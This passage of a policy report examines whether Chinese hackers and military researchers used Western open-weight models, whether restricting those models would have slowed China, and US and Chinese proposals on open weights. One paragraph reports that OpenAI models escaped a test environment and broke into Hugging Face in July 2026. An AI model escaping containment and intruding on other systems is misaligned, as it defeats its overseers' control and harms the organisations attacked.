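If investigators named the model in half of all operations, the lack of reported cases would be strong evidence that hackers rarely used Western open-weight models. If they named it in only 1%, hackers could have used these models in almost 300 operations without a single reported case. The true rate of identification for locally run models is probably closer to the bottom of the table.

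Investigators have named DeepSeek in several cases and Llama in none of them, which suggests that DeepSeek was more popular among these hackers by 2026. Hackers who run either model locally are about equally hard to observe, and a script that calls either one usually contains its name, so comparing Llama with DeepSeek is more informative than comparing it with Claude.

The sample is very small, though. Counting Huapi, whose model was only probably DeepSeek, TeamT5 and Hunt provide four cases of China-linked groups using an open-weight model whose name is known. If Western models had accounted for a quarter of all such use, the chance of getting four Chinese models in a row would still be

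0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

or nearly one in three. Three of the four cases also come from one firm, which may have chosen its examples to illustrate a point about DeepSeek. And if some of those groups used DeepSeek's online service, the comparison with a locally run Llama is less exact. The four cases make it unlikely that Western models dominated, but they cannot rule out regular use.

### Evidence that would count

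The most convincing evidence would be a copy of the model. If UNC6508 left its model files in a victim's cloud system, investigators could identify the model, even a fine-tuned version, by comparing its weights with published ones. Google or the affected institutions may already have this information.

Scripts, settings and logs containing the model's name and the hackers' prompts would be almost as good. A mention of Llama in a settings file would be weak evidence on its own, because many programs list Llama among their default options. Investigators would need signs that the model ran, such as saved output that also appears in the group's malware.

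Hosting companies are another possible source of evidence, since they may keep logs. If the large hosts published threat reports like Google's, outsiders could see whether hackers rent access to Llama or gpt-oss. Such reports would not cover hackers who run the models on private or stolen hardware.

Leaks from contractors could reveal more than any of these. In February 2024 someone published internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the police and intelligence services. The documents exposed its products, prices and customers. Similar documents from 2025 or 2026 could show which models such a company uses every day, including for work that never reaches a victim's computer.

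In every case, investigators would still need separate evidence of who the hackers were. Without it, they could easily mistake a Chinese-speaking criminal who has downloaded Llama for a Chinese state hacker.

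## Would closing Western open models have held China back?

Some American politicians and companies think the West helped China by letting anyone download its models and should have kept the weights private. They are right only if Chinese users gained a lot from Western weights and had no good substitute, and if the West could have enforced a restriction and doing so would have done more good than harm. The case is much stronger for 2023, when Llama had few rivals, than for 2026, when the best open-weight models are Chinese.

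### What the US government decided

President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models in October 2023, and NTIA published it in July 2024. The study assessed marginal risk, the danger that published weights add beyond that of closed models and older technology. By that standard, a military chatbot built on Llama matters only if its developers could not have built an equally good one some other way.

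NTIA thought China could gain from American open models. It wrote that many of them were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, so "countries of concern" could use them instead of paying to develop their own. These countries would also need fewer advanced chips, which could undermine American export controls. But NTIA said the size of the effect on military research was unknown.

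The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but did not rule them out later. It advised the government to monitor specific dangers and act if they passed set thresholds, but admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of them. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* that the report was far more positive about open models than earlier Biden policy, but had less power to set the agenda.

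The Trump administration went further in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), saying the country needed "leading open models founded on American values", which could become global standards in business and research. Companies could use such models with data too sensitive to send to a closed provider, and start-ups would not have to depend on one. The plan left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

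In April 2025 the bipartisan House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek that called for wider export controls, including new restrictions on exporting AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that Anthropic has pressed for tighter scrutiny of open-weight models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would also benefit commercially from limits on free competitors.

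### How much Chinese users gained

Chinese users clearly gained something from Western weights. Meta had done almost all the computation behind ChatBIT, for example. But at $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, training Llama 13B would cost only $135,000 to $270,000. The PLA's average AI contract in 2023 and 2024 was about that large, so the PLA could have paid for the training with the budget of one ordinary project.

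This comparison understates the gain, because it leaves out data, salaries and failed experiments. The six researchers behind ChatBIT would probably have struggled to train a model themselves. Closing Llama would therefore have hurt small teams most, including many with no connection to the army.

NTIA's concern about chips applies more to larger models. Meta used 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. With the 1,024 chips that Baichuan used for its own models, each performing 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same training would have taken

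8.4 × 10²³ / (1,024 × 1.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 53 days. A well-funded Chinese start-up could have managed this in 2023. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, would have kept the same chips busy for six and a half years. By publishing it, Meta gave away far more computation than most Chinese organisations could have afforded. But DeepSeek soon built a better model with less than a tenth of the operations, and no known Chinese military project used the 405B model.

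China's leading labs gained little from the weights of Western open models, because they trained their own. They learned from Llama's design, but to keep that secret the US government would have had to stop Meta from publishing its research as well as its weights.

Western labs have also learned from Chinese ones. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) credits Chinese labs with advances in architecture and training that are now industry standards. If Western governments had restricted published research as well as weights, and China had done the same, Western developers would have lost access to some of this work.

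### How soon a substitute appeared

Suppose that Meta had never published a particular model. A Chinese user would have had to wait until a comparable model came out elsewhere (date S), until the user could train one (T), or until the weights leaked (L). If Meta actually released the model on date R, the delay would have been

D = min(S, T, L) − R

For each Western model, the table uses the first Chinese open-weight model in this report that beat it on a given measure. The gap is therefore an estimate of the longest delay.

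| Western model | Chinese model that beat it | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, February 2023 | Baichuan-7B, June 2023 | C-Eval (Chinese) | 4 months |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | Qwen-14B, September 2023 | C-Eval (Chinese) | 2 months |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | Yi-34B, November 2023 | Ranking of open models | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | Average of four benchmarks | 5 months |
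| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Progress Index | None |

Some Chinese users would not have had to wait even that long. Zhipu and Tsinghua University released ChatGLM-6B in March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta announced Llama. It was about half the size of Llama 13B, but its developers had trained it on Chinese as well as English. A team that mainly wanted a model to answer questions in Chinese could have started with ChatGLM-6B.

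The estimate assumes that the Chinese models would have come out on the same dates if Meta had published nothing. Without Llama's example and the software written for it, Baichuan and Alibaba might have needed longer to release their models. But Chinese developers without Llama would have had more reason to use domestic models, and the companies making those models would have had more reason to publish them. Nobody knows which effect would have been stronger.

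The delays in the table would mainly have affected people who needed a finished model to adapt. Supporters of restriction can reply that four or five months is a long time in AI. Mahmood, who urged Congress to take a harder line, cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Adding four months to that lag would have been a considerable success, but the lag depends on China's best labs, which trained their own models.

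By 2026, closing Western open models would hardly have delayed China. Some Chinese systems still contain Western encoders, but these are already public, and Alibaba has shown that it can train its own. A restriction introduced now would affect only future Western models, and Chinese users would miss those only if they were clearly better than Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen.

### What happened around American chip controls

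Restrictions can also encourage their targets to find alternatives. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They measured how often people "forked" projects (made their own copies of them) in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

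For each group of developers, the researchers calculated

change = average forks per project in a given week − average in the week before the event

Across the four events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project (one extra copy for every seven projects) among developers the study classes as Chinese and by 0.012 (one for every 83) among those it classes as American. The study also compares these changes with those for other kinds of software, which helps control for anything that affected all of a country's developers equally.

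Jin and colleagues say only that the rise is associated with the policy events, and there are good reasons not to infer that the events caused it. Yi-34B was released in the five weeks after the October 2023 controls, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. Both models would have drawn developers to language-model projects without any new American policy. The October 2022 controls came out on the last day of a week-long national holiday in China, so there were probably unusually few forks in the week before. The comparison with other software should correct for some of this, but the headline figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction.

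The study also infers where developers live from the time of day when they fork a repository. It counts forks before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, in which the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing but also cover the European working day and the morning in New York. Because these hours make up 18 of the 24, an even rise in forks across the day would have made the "Chinese" increase three times the "American" one. The reported "Chinese" increase is about 12 times the "American" one, so the unequal hours alone don't explain it, but many of the developers behind it may not have been in China.

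None of the four events concerned open weights, so the study is weak evidence of how Chinese developers would have responded to a ban on them. A developer who cannot buy good chips has more reason to download a free model, wherever it comes from. Closing Western models would have removed some of those models and increased the need for chips. The study does fit the idea that Chinese developers look for whatever is still available.

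### Whether a restriction could have worked

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation argued in 2024 that Meta's licence terms could not stop the Chinese army from using Llama. He was right, so a government that wanted to keep weights out of China would have had to stop developers from publishing them at all, rather than rely on licences.

Even then, some models would have leaked, as the first Llama did. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral AI's customers leaked a large model the company had shared privately. Developers can prevent most leaks by keeping the weights on their own servers, but then even approved outsiders cannot run the model themselves. OpenAI has done this with GPT-4, whose weights have never appeared in public.

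Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter of July 2024, that closing models would not keep them from China because its spies could steal them on a thumb drive. A determined intelligence service may well be able to do this, but it would not necessarily share a stolen model with hundreds of universities, start-ups and police forces. Closing a model could therefore still keep it from most Chinese users. Meta also had a commercial reason to oppose restrictions, since it did not depend on selling access to its models.

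The United States could not have cut off the supply of strong open-weight models alone. Mistral AI is French, and an institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon 40B, another strong open-weight model, in 2023. NTIA pointed out that the risks would remain if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too. An effective restriction would have needed agreement among several governments in 2023, and by 2026 China would have had to agree as well.

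Chinese organisations could also have used closed Western models if open ones had been unavailable. Chinese labs trained on the outputs of Claude and GPT despite Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans, and most documented cases of Chinese state-linked hacking with AI involve closed American models. OpenAI told NTIA that it had been able to disrupt state-affiliated hackers partly because it controls access to its models. NTIA acknowledged this, but added that these cases suggest adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available.

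Restrictions would also have been hard to time. NTIA wrote that they work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model, since afterwards it may be impossible to remove. It recommended measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open one matching it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated this gap at four to seven months for hacking skills in July 2026. The open models closing the gap were mostly Chinese, so a US ban on American releases would have done little to lengthen it.

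### What closing would have cost

NTIA expected restrictions to slow research on AI safety and interpretability, because outside researchers need weights to study how models work. It also warned that investment and talent could move to countries with looser rules, though narrow restrictions on the most dangerous models would do less harm than broad ones. Zuckerberg mainly worried that only a few large companies and America's adversaries would have leading models, while start-ups and universities missed out.

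The agency also saw a diplomatic reason to keep American models open, since developing countries that could use them might rely less on models from countries of concern. Something close to the opposite has since happened, even though American companies remained free to publish. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face that developers have built from Alibaba's Qwen, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. If Western companies had published nothing, Chinese models would probably have taken the lead sooner.

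An incident from July 2026 shows how closing Western open models could harm defenders. According to Uren, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the safeguards hindered them because the providers could not tell whether the staff were investigating an attack or carrying one out. The company instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Uren cites the case as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models in the United States. It also supports having Western open-weight models, since Hugging Face had to turn to a model from a company on the Entity List.

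Open models also have drawbacks, many of which have nothing to do with China. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would take a few thousand dollars of computing. If removing them leads to a serious attack, a restriction that seemed too burdensome in 2024 may seem worthwhile in hindsight.

There is no good way to measure all these effects on a single scale. In 2023, restricting open models could have delayed small Chinese teams and military researchers by a few months, but it would have considerably hindered Western research, and there was a real chance that the models would leak. Someone who thought those months were valuable could reasonably have supported a restriction. The case is much weaker in 2026, because a restriction would deny China very little and leave everyone else more dependent on Chinese models.

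### Proposals in Washington

American policy has moved in the same direction. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China wanted to restrict exports of AI models, but by November 2026 its Republican chairman wanted the government to help American companies publish them. He and the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. Eleven days later, Amazon released Ergo, a strong candidate to be such a model.

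The chairmen made 12 recommendations, which the contents page published by the House Homeland Security Committee divides into five groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Build the American alternative | A national open-weight initiative |
| Know what is running | A standard for recording where models come from; a list of the AI components in each product |
| Share threat information and strengthen defences | Systematic tests of Chinese models |
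| Impose costs on illicit extraction | Measures against unauthorised distillation |
| Set durable rules and work with allies | Long-term rules, cooperation with other governments |

Smalley describes most of the specific measures, though how some examples are grouped in the table is inferred from the headings. The chairmen asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their products, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

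If this works, the Chinese army will be able to download the results. That would matter little while Chinese models are about as good. But if American open-weight models pulled well ahead, the committees would face the same question as in 2023, about far more capable models. The published headings and summaries don't cover how the committees would handle it.

Other proposals also favour American open models. Representative Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to their adoption and work with American companies. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that the bill would also publicise the risks of Chinese models.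 The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect people from liability if they met certain conditions.

Williams (2026), of the Washington think tank CSIS, argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States bet on leading through its most advanced models and could now be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority.

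Technology companies mostly want to keep access open. In the letter Nvidia published in July, it and 24 other companies asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and evaluations (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

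The administration's plans concern the use of Chinese models more than the release of American ones. The Jerusalem Post reports that the administration was considering making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese AI. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models* that American labs regard these models as "essentially stolen goods", a complaint that disclosure would not address.

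### Proposals in Beijing

The Chinese government may limit open releases before the American government does. In July 2026 officials discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models at meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Claude Mythos had increased interest in protecting Chinese technology.

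Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a speech in Shanghai. Some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thought the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign company could still send requests to a model running in China, but might not be able to run it on its own servers. If it couldn't, it would lose the main advantages of an open-weight model, including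 the privacy that Hugging Face needed.

Six days later, an account affiliated with state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that, at least for now, the government wants to approve open releases individually rather than end them.
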